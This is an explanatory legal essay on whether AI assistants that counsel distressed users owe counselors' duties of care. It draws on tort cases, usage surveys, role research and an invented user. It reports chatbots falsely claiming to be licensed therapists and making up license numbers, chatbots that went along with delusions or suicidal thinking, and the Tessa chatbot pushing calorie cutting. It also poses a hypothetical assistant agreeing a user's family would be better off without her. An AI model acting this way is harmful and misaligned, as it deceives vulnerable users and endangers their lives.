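# Should an AI assistant that acts as a counselor owe a counselor's duties of care?

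## What is a clinical duty of care, and who owes one?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone or, in some relationships, to protect them. Counselors, psychologists and psychiatrists owe this duty to the people they treat, and their professions add others, such as keeping confidences and not dropping a client mid-treatment. Since late 2022, many people have sought similar help from general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that companies do not market as therapy. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, cites survey data suggesting that more Americans may now get mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other single provider. It is still unclear what the companies legally owe these users, as the legal scholar Anat Lior wrote in *Tarasoff Meets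 the AI Age* (2026).

Ruth, an invented user, first opened a general-purpose assistant for help with a household budget. For two months now she has written to it every night at about eleven about her failing marriage and, increasingly, about her despair and not seeing the point of going on. The assistant replies with sympathy, asks how long she has felt this way, suggests breathing exercises, drafts things she might tell her husband, and draws on what she wrote the week before. She has told nobody else. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, states in its terms of service that the product is no substitute for professional care, but Ruth clicked past that page long ago.

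### Negligence in four steps

If Ruth came to harm, she or her family might sue the provider for negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. They would have to prove the four elements that the California courts named in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018): the provider owed Ruth care (duty), it fell short of that care (breach), its failure caused her injury (causation), and she suffered a loss that the law compensates (damages). Causation would be in doubt if her despair might have led to the same harm without the assistant.

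Breach depends on the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution a court expects. Ordinary care is the care a sensible person or company would take. Professional care is the higher standard of a reasonably skilled counselor. Ruth's lawyers could therefore establish a duty and still fail to prove breach if the court held the provider only to ordinary care and the replies were merely unskilled.

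Duty comes first in practice as well as in logic, because it is a question of law that a judge can settle before a jury sees any evidence. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them. The trial court dismissed both claims, ruling that neither body owed the athletes a duty. An appeals court revived the claim against the national taekwondo body, which had registered the coach and could discipline him, but not the claim against the United States Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court affirmed in an opinion by Justice Kruger (2021), so the case against the committee ended with no finding on whether it had been careless. If a provider persuaded a judge that it owed Ruth no duty, the claim against it would be dismissed just as early.

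### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

American law treats a person who endangers someone very differently from a person who fails to help. Everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. Nobody, as a rule, has a duty to rescue: someone who comes across a stranger drowning may legally walk on. Kruger gave the usual reasons for this rule, among them individual freedom and the difficulty of writing a workable rule for a case where fifty people might all have failed to help. (The second reason has little force for Ruth. At eleven at night there are not fifty bystanders, only one service on the other end of the conversation.)

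Two versions of Ruth's transcript show when the provider's ordinary duty of care covers her complaint. In the first, the assistant agrees with her that her family would be better off without her. If a court accepts that these replies increased the danger she was in, the ordinary duty applies, and she need not show that anyone acted as a counselor. In the second, the replies are kind and the marriage advice is sensible, but over sixty nights the assistant never asks whether she is thinking of suicide and never mentions a crisis line or a doctor. Her complaint is then that the provider did not protect her from a danger it did not create. For that she needs some further ground of duty, and the assistant's role matters most in this version.

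The line is less clear than the old contrast between acts and omissions suggests. Kruger rejected those terms as imprecise and instead asked whether the defendant's entire conduct created a risk of harm, a test from the Restatement, an influential summary of American common law. Under that test, Ruth's lawyers could argue that even the conversations in the kind transcript left her worse off, if two months of talking every night replaced calls she would otherwise have made to a friend or therapist. They would need evidence that this happened. Involvement in someone's life is not enough, because a defendant can be more involved than a bystander and still have played no meaningful part in exposing the person to harm.

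A defendant who did not create the danger can still owe a duty in two main ways. One is through an undertaking, which means that a person who chooses to help someone must do so with reasonable care. The other is through a special relationship, which creates a duty to act that strangers don't have. This can be a relationship with the person in danger, who then has a right to expect protection, as guests do from an innkeeper. It can also be a relationship with a dangerous person whose conduct the defendant has some ability to control, as parents do with their children.

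In *Regents*, a California case that arose from a student's attack on a classmate at the University of California, Los Angeles, the court described what special relationships have in common. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The duty is owed to a limited group rather than the public at large, and the party that owes it often profits from the relationship. Two of these features fit Ruth's case well, because she depends on the service and the provider gains money or business from her use. The provider's control is more doubtful, since it can decide how the assistant replies and put a crisis number on her screen but cannot see into her home or go there. Its users are a defined group, but there may be hundreds of millions of them, and the court thought a special relationship justifiable partly because owing the duty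 to only a small group limits the burden.

The same opinion shows how such a duty could be limited. The court held that colleges must protect students during curricular activities, but not in every part of their lives. By analogy, a provider might owe Ruth protection during the nightly conversations, but not when she returns to her budget.

In California, a court that finds a special relationship still weighs policy considerations, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct is connected to it, what burden the duty would impose and whether insurance is available. Other states use different tests. In *Avitia v. Crisis Preparation and Recovery Inc* (Bolick, 2023), the Arizona Supreme Court held that mental health professionals owe third parties a duty because of their special relationship and public policy, not because the harm was foreseeable. A plaintiff in Arizona who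 could show only that the provider should have foreseen the harm would therefore have a weak case.

### What a human counselor owes

Had Ruth taken her evenings to a counselor, the relationship would have been plain and the duties detailed. The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) is a convenient source for them, and eight bear on her situation:

- Competence. Counselors work only within the limits of their education, training and supervised experience. They avoid techniques that substantial evidence suggests are harmful, even when the client asks for them.
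- Risk assessment. Counselors must try to identify situations that call for breaking a confidence, which they can hardly do without finding out whether a client is in danger.
- Informed consent. Counselors explain, in writing and aloud, what the service is for, its risks and limits, their own qualifications and the part technology plays. They return to the subject as the work goes on.
- Confidentiality. They disclose what a client tells them only with consent or with sound legal or ethical justification, and then only the essentials.
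- Boundaries. Romance with a client is forbidden, as is a personal relationship online. A counselor who wants to move from individual work to couples work, or to mediating between spouses, needs the client's consent to the change.
- Referral. A counselor who lacks the competence to help suggests someone better placed. If the client refuses, the counselor ends the relationship.
- Continuity. Counselors do not abandon clients, and they help arrange for treatment to continue through illness, vacations and the end of the relationship.
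- Protection of third parties. Confidentiality gives way where disclosure is necessary to protect identified people from serious and foreseeable harm. California's high court turned a therapist's concern for such people into a duty in tort in the *Tarasoff* case of 1976.

Duties on the list can conflict. A counselor who lacked the competence to help Ruth would have to stop seeing her if she declined a referral, but would also have to avoid abandoning her. Human counselors manage this with a final session, a call to a colleague, and a scheduled appointment. The association has been revising the code and promised on its page for the 2026 edition to release a final text that fall.

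### Three sources of obligation

A counselor who breaks one of these rules may answer to a court, a state licensing board, a professional association, or all three. This matters for Ruth because only some of these bodies have authority over a technology company.

Tort duties protect the injured person, who can sue for money. A court can find that someone owes such a duty whether or not they hold a professional title. Bad advice is the clearest example. The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* collects reports of chatbots that went along with delusions or facilitated suicidal thinking, and argues that licensed professionals who gave similar advice would probably risk malpractice suits. But a clinician's duty generally depends on having a patient. A Missouri practice guide, *Section 12 Legal Principles* (2006), gives the general rule that health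 care professionals owe a duty only to patients with whom they have entered a relationship, "either expressly or implicitly", so the relationship can exist without anyone having stated it.

Counselors owe duties to a licensing board, which protects the public by controlling who holds a license. The board can discipline a counselor even if the client was not injured and does not sue. An unlicensed company cannot lose a license, but states can act against those who practice without one.

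Ethics codes bind the members of the association that wrote them, and an AI provider belongs to no such association. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT), whose revised code took effect in January 2026, enforces its standards through an ethics committee and requires members to meet the code where it is stricter than the law. The code also includes "aspirational" core values, which guide members but are not grounds for a complaint. The American Counseling Association warns in its code that a breach does not necessarily create legal liability.

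One body sometimes adopts another's rules. Kaplan (2006), in *Ethics Update*, reports that 22 state licensing boards judged ethics complaints by the counseling association's code that year. A rule filing published by the Arkansas Secretary of State in 2004 uses the association's wording for its ban on abandoning clients. The profession, licensing boards and courts can all enforce confidentiality. The rules on gifts and bartering are mainly a matter for the profession, and it would be unusual for a jury to decide a case about them. Anyone who argues that an AI assistant should have "a counselor's duties" therefore has to explain which body would enforce each one.

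### Two standards

Whether Ruth's provider owes her any of these duties depends on the test a court or legislature uses to decide if an assistant counts as a counselor. The functional-role standard bases duties on what the assistant does for a user, whatever anyone calls it, while the claimed-role standard bases them on what the assistant or its provider says it is.

Under the functional-role standard, Ruth has a good argument that the provider owes her the duties that go with a counselor's work, because the assistant has invited disclosure, explored her distress and proposed ways of coping night after night. Under the claimed-role standard, the provider owes her only ordinary care, because it sold a general tool and stated that the tool was no substitute for professional care. That answer changes if the assistant told her one night that it was a licensed therapist. *Forensic Violations and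 Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* recounts that journalists at 404 Media found chatbots on Character AI and Meta AI that claimed to be licensed and made up license numbers. A claimed-role standard therefore needs a rule for cases where the company's terms conflict with what its product told the user.

Existing practice gives each standard some support. Courts deciding whether a special relationship exists consider dependence and control, which are facts about how two parties deal with each other. The counseling profession gives considerable weight to labels. Its members must describe their credentials accurately, and when they give advice through broadcasts, articles or applications, they must take reasonable precautions against encouraging the audience to infer a counseling relationship. This rule implies that a professional can offer psychological advice to strangers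 without taking them on as clients. An AI provider could fairly ask for the same freedom, although an AI assistant, unlike a broadcast, replies to each user and can remember earlier conversations.

An advantage of the claimed-role standard is that a company can know its obligations before it launches a product. Its weakness is that the company chooses the claim that determines those obligations. The editorial describes companies already using this loophole by presenting their products as life advice, coaching or support to avoid the word "therapy".

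### Who would inherit, and what

An assistant has no assets, cannot be sued and cannot hold a license, so any legal duty falls on the provider, though what the assistant should have done on the fortieth night still matters for design. Lior frames the question as one about AI companies, and sees an advantage in this because a court can examine human choices about oversight and monitoring without having to find a technical defect in the model. This widens the evidence in Ruth's case, since her lawyers could ask what the provider tested, what its automated filters flagged, and whether any employee read the flags.

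A provider could "inherit" a counselor's duties in three ways. It could take on all of them, though some would fit badly. For example, a provider that had to end the relationship whenever a user declined a referral would cut Ruth off at the worst hour of her day. It could take on only some, such as competence and referral without the full duty of confidentiality. Or it could take on an adapted set, in which each duty keeps its purpose but changes its form. Continuity, for instance, would concern what happens to Ruth when the company retires the model she has been talking to, more than what happens during vacations. Lior leans toward adaptation for the one duty she examines, protection against violence and possibly self-harm, and expects courts to arrive at a narrow, tailored duty. Part of her reason is scale. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, while a provider holds the private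 conversations of millions of people, and a broad duty to act on them could give it a reason to watch everyone.

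## When is an assistant acting as a counselor?

The functional-role standard requires a way to tell when an assistant is doing a counselor's work, and its practical importance depends on how often assistants do that work. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* gives a figure of 24% for the share of US adults who had used language models for mental health purposes, based on a representative sample of 2,000. It also includes another US survey, in which 49% of people who reported mental health problems had used chatbots for support.

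Both figures are easy to overinterpret. The 24% comes from *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a preprint that warns that its sample probably contains too many technology adopters. Its adjusted estimate is 13 to 17 million adults, or roughly 6% of the adult population. The 49% comes from Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025), a survey of 499 adults recruited through the online panel Prolific in February 2025. The survey included only people who had an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model, a restriction the Stanford brief does not mention. Of those who had used a language model for support, 64% had done so for at least four months, so Ruth's two months would not be unusual.

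### How many people use assistants this way

Several pollsters have asked about this since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey, and KFF (2026), a health policy organization, polled Americans within days of it. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* covers an earlier poll, and Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* covers one for George Mason University. Two similar surveys covered people aged 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025) reports the first, and Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) describes the second, which RAND researchers led.

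| Source | Sample and date | Use asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* | 1,058 people aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Verasight | 1,519 US adults, September 2025 | Mental health or emotional support, ever | 22% (11% in the past 30 days) |
| Click2Houston | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
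| Open Minds | 507 adults, December 2025 | Help managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% (20% of chatbot users) |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% (28% of those aged 18–29) |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the surveys' wording. The George Mason question covers anyone who has asked a chatbot for help with stress, and more than half said yes. KFF's question includes people who only looked up symptoms. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns as one would with a companion, the share fell to 9%, almost the same as Pew's 10% for emotional support. About one in ten American adults is therefore a reasonable estimate for use like Ruth's, although neither question distinguishes people who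 did this on one evening from people who did it on sixty.

Different wording may also explain part of the rise among young people. The Washington Times (2026) describes the later survey as covering people who felt "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", but the earlier question did not mention stress. Nearly two-thirds of young users in the later survey had told nobody about it.

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support are higher among AI users than among all adults. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and arrived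 at about 27%. They also found that polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while online polls that did not averaged 36%. Some answers in the unverified polls may have come from bots.

Much of this use involves products not sold as therapy. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of the people who had turned to chatbots for support reported using general-purpose ones, and 29% reported using ones built for mental health.

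Companies can count conversations instead of asking people. In a 2025 study that Bodner and colleagues describe, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude as "affective," a category that ran from psychotherapy-like talk to practicing conversational skills. The share of users who have such conversations could still be large, because someone who uses Claude to write code all day may bring up a divorce once a month.

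OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.15% also show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap somewhat. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million that February. At that size, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

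### The role assigned and the role performed

These counts cover what users bring to an assistant but very little of what it does in reply. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies the replies using role theory, which separates the role others assign to someone from the role that person performs. Its opening example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association deployed in 2023 as a supportive companion for people with eating disorders. In practice, Tessa directed users toward cutting calories and monitoring their weight, as a weight-loss coach would. It would therefore count as a companion under a claimed-role standard and as a coach under a functional-role standard.

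The researchers gathered 7,515 conversations from 13 public datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The conversations covered counseling, peer support and motivational interviewing, a method that helps people change a habit by drawing out their own reasons. The researchers cut them into 99,872 short segments, each consisting of a person's message, the supporter's reply and the person's next message. Two of them labeled several hundred segments by hand, and a language model then labeled the whole collection. On test segments where the two humans agreed with each other, the model matched them 81% of the time on how the supporter responded and 91% of the time on the kind of support. Crossing those two labels gives eight roles:

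| How the supporter responds | Attending to feelings | Offering practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Exploring: asks what lies behind a feeling | Suggesting: asks whether a practical step is open to the person |
| Repeats back | Reflecting: restates what the person means | Formulating: sums up the problem, for instance as symptoms of anxiety |
| Acknowledges | Affirming: reassures or praises | Relating: tells what helped in a similar situation |
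| Advises | Reframing: offers another way to see the matter | Directing: recommends what to do |

Formulating and Relating were so rare that the researchers left them out of the later analysis. All eight are conversational moves, and a good friend makes most of them. Counselors differ from friends in how often they make each one. Human counselors spent about half their turns Exploring and a fifth Reflecting. Human peer supporters spent 42% of their turns Affirming and told people what to do more often than counselors did.

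AI supporters favored Exploring and rarely reflected. Their odds of Reflecting rather than Exploring were less than a tenth of a human supporter's. That an assistant does not talk the way counselors do would be a weak defense for its provider, because a human counselor who asked question after question and never took in the answers would still owe clients care. A provider can also change the mix of roles its assistant takes. In simulated conversations, Ting and colleagues closed 70–85% of the gap between the AI and human profiles by prompting a model before each turn with a role that a human would plausibly take next.

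Roles blend even within a single reply. A typical AI turn in the counseling data reflected a feeling, validated it and asked a question, and people tended to answer only the question. From turn to turn, though, the role changed less than it does among humans. In conversations between a human and an AI, the role switched on 36% of consecutive turns, against 62% when both parties were human. (The largest dataset that the study files under human–AI pairs contains human counselors' replies to clients whose words a model had rewritten, so if those conversations count toward the 36%, the figure partly describes humans.)

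The researchers consider this rigidity a risk because good support depends on noticing when a role no longer fits. Suppose Ruth moves one night from complaining about her husband to saying that she sees no point in going on. The assistant should then change its approach, but one that does not drift from its role would continue with the same gentle questions.

The earlier research that Ting and colleagues review gives better evidence of role drift. It found that models depart from their assigned personas over long interactions. Users contribute to this drift by treating a tool as a confidant or a partner. The AROMA data come mostly from single text sessions, so they offer little evidence on how an assistant's role might change between Ruth's first week and her eighth.

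Users' expectations are a poor condition for a counselor's duties because they can conflict, though they can still support other evidence that an assistant is acting as a counselor. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026), 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18 to 24 designed chatbots for mental health support during a two-day workshop. They wanted a chatbot to make clear at the start which kinds of support it can and cannot give. They also imagined it in therapeutic roles suited to their cultures, starting with questions about ethnicity and home life, much like a counselor's intake interview. They disagreed about what place AI should have in formal mental health care. The sample is too small to represent young adults generally, but the designs suggest that the same user may want both a therapist's attention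 and a notice that the product is not a therapist.

### A test with five signs

A usable test has to rest on facts that a court could find in transcripts and company records. Five seem most useful:

- Repeated disclosure of distress. The user describes their own emotional trouble on several occasions, which separates Ruth from someone who once looked up the symptoms of depression.
- Therapeutic technique. The assistant explores feelings, reflects them back, reframes thoughts or sets coping exercises, and does more than supply facts.
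- Memory across sessions. The assistant draws on earlier conversations, so that the talks become one continuing piece of work.
- Reliance. The user turns to the assistant by habit or in place of other people.
- The provider's knowledge. The company's systems have detected the pattern, or would detect it if someone looked at what they already record.

The test should require both disclosure and technique, which show that something like counseling is taking place. It should also require either memory or reliance, which show that the counseling has become a relationship. Reliance should be enough without memory, since someone can counsel a person without remembering earlier conversations. Simply adding up the four signs would be misleading because they bear on different matters.

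The provider's knowledge affects whether it is fair to hold the company responsible, not what the assistant does. That knowledge has to include what the company could easily have learned, or a provider could escape the duty by switching off its filters. OpenAI measures emotional reliance and has added it to the standard safety tests for new models, so it could hardly deny knowing that some users rely on its models emotionally. But it could know how common these users are without knowing that Ruth is one of them.

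Denying that an assistant acts as a counselor does not affect the result of this test. Bodner and colleagues suggest that some chatbots may already be delivering what formal definitions call therapy, despite denials meant to avoid regulators. A court would look at the conversations, regardless of the terms of service or how a licensing statute defines therapy.

### Three users

A man tells the assistant that his manager humiliated him in a meeting and that he feels awful. It sympathizes and asks what happened. He explains, thanks it and never returns to the subject. The assistant has not acted as a counselor, because he disclosed distress only once, it used no more technique than a bartender would, it kept no memory of the conversation and he did not come to rely on it. The answer is less clear if his one message mentions a plan to kill himself. A volunteer on a crisis line does a counselor's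 work in a single call with a stranger, and a test that requires a continuing relationship would miss the equivalent conversation with an assistant. The test needs an exception for acute danger, under which it is enough that the person discloses the crisis and the assistant tries to talk them through it.

Ruth's first month of nightly talks easily meets the test. In the transcript, she repeatedly confides in the assistant, which uses counseling techniques and remembers what she has told it. She confides in nobody else. The only doubt is about what the provider knew, and company records could settle that.

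In her case, it is hard to say when the assistant began acting as a counselor. On the second night her situation looked much like that of the man with the bad manager, and by the thirtieth the assistant's role was clear, but no particular night marks the change. A court can decide the case without an exact date if the harm came late. A provider needs a rule it can program, such as treating the assistant as a counselor once half of a user's conversations over two weeks involve distress, and any such threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

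A sister who listened every night would also show most of the signs, but nobody would hold her to a counselor's duties. The test therefore suits only companies that offer a service to the public and gain from its use, a feature that the court in *Regents* associated with special relationships.

The third user is a novelist who asks the assistant to play a therapist treating her character, a widower who wants to die. She returns to the scene every night for a month. The assistant uses many therapeutic techniques and remembers the widower's history, and she relies on its help to finish the book. But the distress belongs to a character, so the assistant is helping with fiction.

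Whether an assistant is acting as a counselor depends on whose distress it is, which the provider cannot observe. A request to pretend does not show that the distress is fictional. One respondent told Sentio University that they had asked a model to pretend to be a therapist trained in dialectical behavior therapy, a method for managing intense emotions, and then discussed real triggers and relationships with it. If a user writing a story slips from "he" to "I", or describes a widower whose circumstances match their own, the assistant has reason to ask whether the story is about them. The question would briefly irritate a real novelist, and someone using the story as cover might not answer honestly.

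### Reply, conversation, history or product

Judging the cases of these three users requires looking at more than one reply. The assistant might send Ruth, on her fortieth night, the same words it sent the man with the bad manager, and those words could be fine for him but negligent for her. OpenAI similarly says of its own training that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something very different alongside earlier signs of distress.

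A whole conversation is a better unit for identifying counseling technique, since the mix of techniques only appears over many turns. But looking at one conversation at a time still misses what builds up across them. Each of Ruth's evening conversations, read alone, could pass for a sympathetic chat about a bad marriage.

Her history shows the pattern, but someone has to keep that history and analyze it, which raises Lior's worry about surveillance again. The record will also have gaps, because people delete chats, turn off memory or confide in two services. A fair limit is the record that the assistant can use when it replies. If it can recall Ruth's marriage to make an answer more personal, the provider has little basis for saying that consulting the same record for her safety would be too intrusive.

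Classifying by product is the most predictable approach, since a company could learn its duties before launch. But it would make a general-purpose assistant a counselor to all of its users or to none of them. In the Pew survey, 20% of chatbot users had sought emotional support or advice, and 86% had searched for information. The Stanford brief recommends separate legal designations for therapeutic products and general-purpose models. This would work for the product it lists as "CounselorGPT", but Ruth's assistant would count as general-purpose however she used it.

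A court could use different units for different questions. It would look at Ruth's history to decide whether the provider owed her a counselor's duties, and at particular replies and conversations, in light of that history, to decide whether the provider breached them. It would consider the product as a whole when deciding what the provider should have prepared before Ruth first opened it. A company whose own estimates imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a user like her.

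## Have courts held unlicensed counselors to a clinician's duties?

American courts have held unlicensed practitioners to a professional's level of skill when their treatment injured someone. They have been much more reluctant to hold unlicensed counselors liable for failing to prevent a suicide. For the transcript in which the assistant agreed that Ruth's family would be better off without her, the closest precedents are the cases on careless treatment. For the one in which it was kind for sixty nights and never mentioned a doctor, the closest is a suicide case that a California church won in 1988.

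### Skill undertaken and skill claimed

Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is the usual rule on how much skill a practitioner owes. Anyone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities, "unless he represents that he has greater or less skill or knowledge". In *Fantini v. Alexander* (1980), the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division quoted the section and applied it to a karate teacher.

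This rule combines the functional-role and claimed-role standards. The service a person undertakes sets the starting level of skill, and the person's claims can raise or lower it. According to a comment to the section, someone who makes it clear that they have less than the usual minimum skill must use only the skill they claim. A provider would argue that its terms of service make its lower skill clear, but they may not have done so for Ruth, who clicked past them long ago.

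A professional's claim of expertise can raise the standard of care, as in the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Duffey Law Office, S.C. v. Tank Transport, Inc* (1995). A labor lawyer designed a pension arrangement for a trucking company, and a federal court later ordered the company to pay the pension fund about $245,000. The appeals court held that a lawyer who claims more expertise than the average lawyer must show the skill that goes with the claim. The Wisconsin Civil Jury Instructions (2025) apply this rule whether or not the lawyer used the restricted title "specialist". By the same reasoning, a provider that advertised its assistant as unusually good at emotional support could raise its own standard without using the word "therapist".

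Section 299A leaves open which trade a court should use for comparison. In *Tydings v. Loewenstein*, a Delaware construction case, the plaintiffs wanted the jury to compare the builder with skilled bulkhead contractors, but the judge told it to use other construction contractors in the county. Ruth's lawyers would ask for a comparison with counselors, and the provider would ask for one with other general-purpose assistants. The provider's comparison would make the industry's usual practice the standard, even if that practice were poor. In 2025, the American Law Institute's members approved a newer draft on the same subject, covering professionals and skilled trades, in *Torts Concluding Provisions*.

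### The chiropractor without a license

*Brown v. Shyne*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1926, is the classic case on injury by an unlicensed practitioner. A woman became paralyzed after nine treatments by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine, and a jury awarded her $10,000. The trial judge had told the jurors they could treat the missing license as some evidence of negligence.

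Judge Lehman, writing for the court, rejected that instruction and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that a license adds nothing to a practitioner's skill, and that the lack of one does not itself injure a patient if the practitioner is skilled. But the chiropractor still had to meet the standards of those who treat patients lawfully, even though he had presented himself as a chiropractor and never as a physician, because "in offering to treat the plaintiff" he had held himself out as qualified to do so.

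Lehman therefore treated the offer of treatment as a claim of competence. If a court accepted that reasoning for an assistant, the functional-role and claimed-role standards would differ much less, because an assistant that proposed exercises for Ruth's despair would thereby claim to know which exercises help. Her lawyers still could not win by showing that the assistant had no license. They would have to prove that a competent counselor would have answered differently and that the difference caused her injury.

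The chiropractor allegedly injured his patient with his own hands, so no one had to ask whether he owed the patient a duty. In the California case, the court based its decision on whether a duty existed.

### Kenneth Nally and his church

Kenneth Nally, who had attended Grace Community Church in Los Angeles since 1974, died by suicide in April 1979 at age 24. According to the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the church had about 30 pastoral counselors for a congregation of more than 10,000. In early 1978 Nally met five times with one of them, Pastor Rea, to talk about his girlfriend and his family. A year later, while taking an antidepressant prescribed by a general practitioner, he told another pastor, Thomson, that he had once considered suicide. Thomson thought suicide was a "vague possibility" and counseled him from scripture.

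That March, Nally attempted suicide. In the hospital he told Rea and the senior pastor, MacArthur, that he was sorry he had not succeeded. Neither told Nally's doctors or parents. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Nally v. Grace Community Church of the Valley* (1987), Rea explained at trial that telling them would have been like calling the fire department when firemen were already at the fire.

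A hospital psychiatrist advised Nally to commit himself to a psychiatric hospital, but he and his father were reluctant. Nally went to stay with MacArthur, who urged him to keep his appointments with the psychiatrist and sent him to another doctor. That doctor also recommended a psychiatric hospital. The psychiatrist then offered to arrange an involuntary commitment, but Nally's parents refused. Eleven days before his death, Nally asked Thomson whether Christians who die by suicide are still saved. Thomson replied that a saved person is always saved, but that it was wrong to think in such terms. He also made Nally an appointment for a physical examination.

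Nally's parents sued the church and four pastors for "clergyman malpractice". The trial judge ended the case after hearing the parents' evidence, but the Court of Appeal revived it by a 2–1 vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *Appeal Court Reinstates ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Suit for New Trial* reported. The majority in effect adopted a functional-role standard, holding that anyone who enters a counseling relationship with a suicidal person owes that person care, whether or not a church employs them. Counselors who could not prescribe drugs or start a hospital commitment might have to refer the person to someone who could.

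The state's high court reversed. All seven justices agreed that the parents should lose, but they split 5–2 on whether the counselors had a duty of care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide*. Chief Justice Lucas wrote for the majority that "nontherapist counselors", meaning people without a psychotherapist's license who counsel others on emotional or spiritual problems, have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a licensed professional.

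### Do the court's reasons fit a company?

California courts had required hospitals to prevent suicides among patients in their custody, and had recognized malpractice claims against psychiatrists who treated suicidal patients badly. Lucas began by distinguishing those cases, because the pastors had no custody of Nally and no control over his surroundings. A provider has no control over Ruth's surroundings either, so the same reasoning would protect it from a duty to keep her alive. The reasoning is much weaker against a duty to tell her to see a doctor, which requires control only over the assistant's own words. The Court of Appeal had not clearly distinguished the two duties. Lucas listed six of its descriptions of the new duty, which ranged from referring a person to taking "appropriate measures" to prevent a suicide.

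He also found the link between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits, so one more referral would have changed little. Ruth has told nobody except the assistant, so a referral could matter far more to her. Her family would still have to show that she would have followed it, and Nally had refused hospitalization when a doctor recommended it in person.

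Another part of the opinion is worse for Ruth. The parents argued that the pastors knew of the danger, but Lucas wrote that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. So records showing that the provider's filters flagged her messages would help her lawyers on other points, but in California they would not establish the special relationship she needs.

The majority's main policy concern was that liability would deter people from helping. A duty to refer might "stifle all gratuitous or religious counseling", and California had passed several laws that shield volunteers who give first aid or join rescues. Lucas wrote of "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships". A company that charges for subscriptions, or otherwise gains from Ruth's use, is not a volunteer, and it can include the cost of lawsuits in its prices. It could still react as Lucas feared,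 because the easiest way to avoid a counselor's duties would be to have the assistant end the conversation at the first mention of despair.

Lucas also feared that people would stop confiding in counselors if a confidence could lead to forced hospitalization. This concern applies to assistants too, perhaps more strongly, since people may confide in software because it will not call anyone. It is a good argument against a duty to report Ruth, but not against a duty to advise her, since advice stays inside the conversation.

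The majority also doubted that any standard existed for untrained counselors. Four experts had testified that a counselor should look into a person's suicidal tendencies and encourage them to get professional help. Lucas thought these standards were vague, depended on each counselor's preferences, and had not been adopted by any organized body. Churches also differed in theology, so a court that set one standard for all of them might violate the Constitution.

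A commercial assistant raises no theological problem, and the standard for judging it would be less vague. A company writes instructions for how its model should answer people in distress, and it can test whether the model follows them. Those instructions would be a poor standard by themselves, because a company could lower its duty by writing fewer of them. Outside experts could supply the rest. In the karate case, a student with about 20 hours of instruction was kicked in the head during a demonstration fight. The trial judge threw out the claim because he thought the plaintiff's expert had not shown an accepted standard for when a student may fight. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division disagreed, although the expert had admitted that instructors often broke the standard. If one karate teacher's testimony can establish a standard for sparring, experts can probably establish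 one for replying to someone who says she sees no point in going on.

### What the church had claimed

In a footnote, the *Nally* majority did not rule out liability for unlicensed counselors "who hold themselves out as professionals". *Nally* is therefore the strongest authority for the claimed-role standard, because it held that offering counseling created no duty to refer but left open that claiming to be a professional might create one.

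Justice Kaufman, joined by Justice Broussard, thought the church had made such a claim. It ran scheduled counseling sessions, and about half of the people who sought counseling in 1979 came from outside the congregation. Thomson's guide for biblical counselors put deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia within a pastoral counselor's competence. The majority relied instead on MacArthur's testimony that the church had no professional or clinical counseling ministry. Seven judges with the same record could not agree on what the church had claimed to be, which weakens the argument that a claimed-role standard is easy to apply. Judges would have even more grounds for disagreement if a company's advertisements, terms of service and chatbot all described the product differently.

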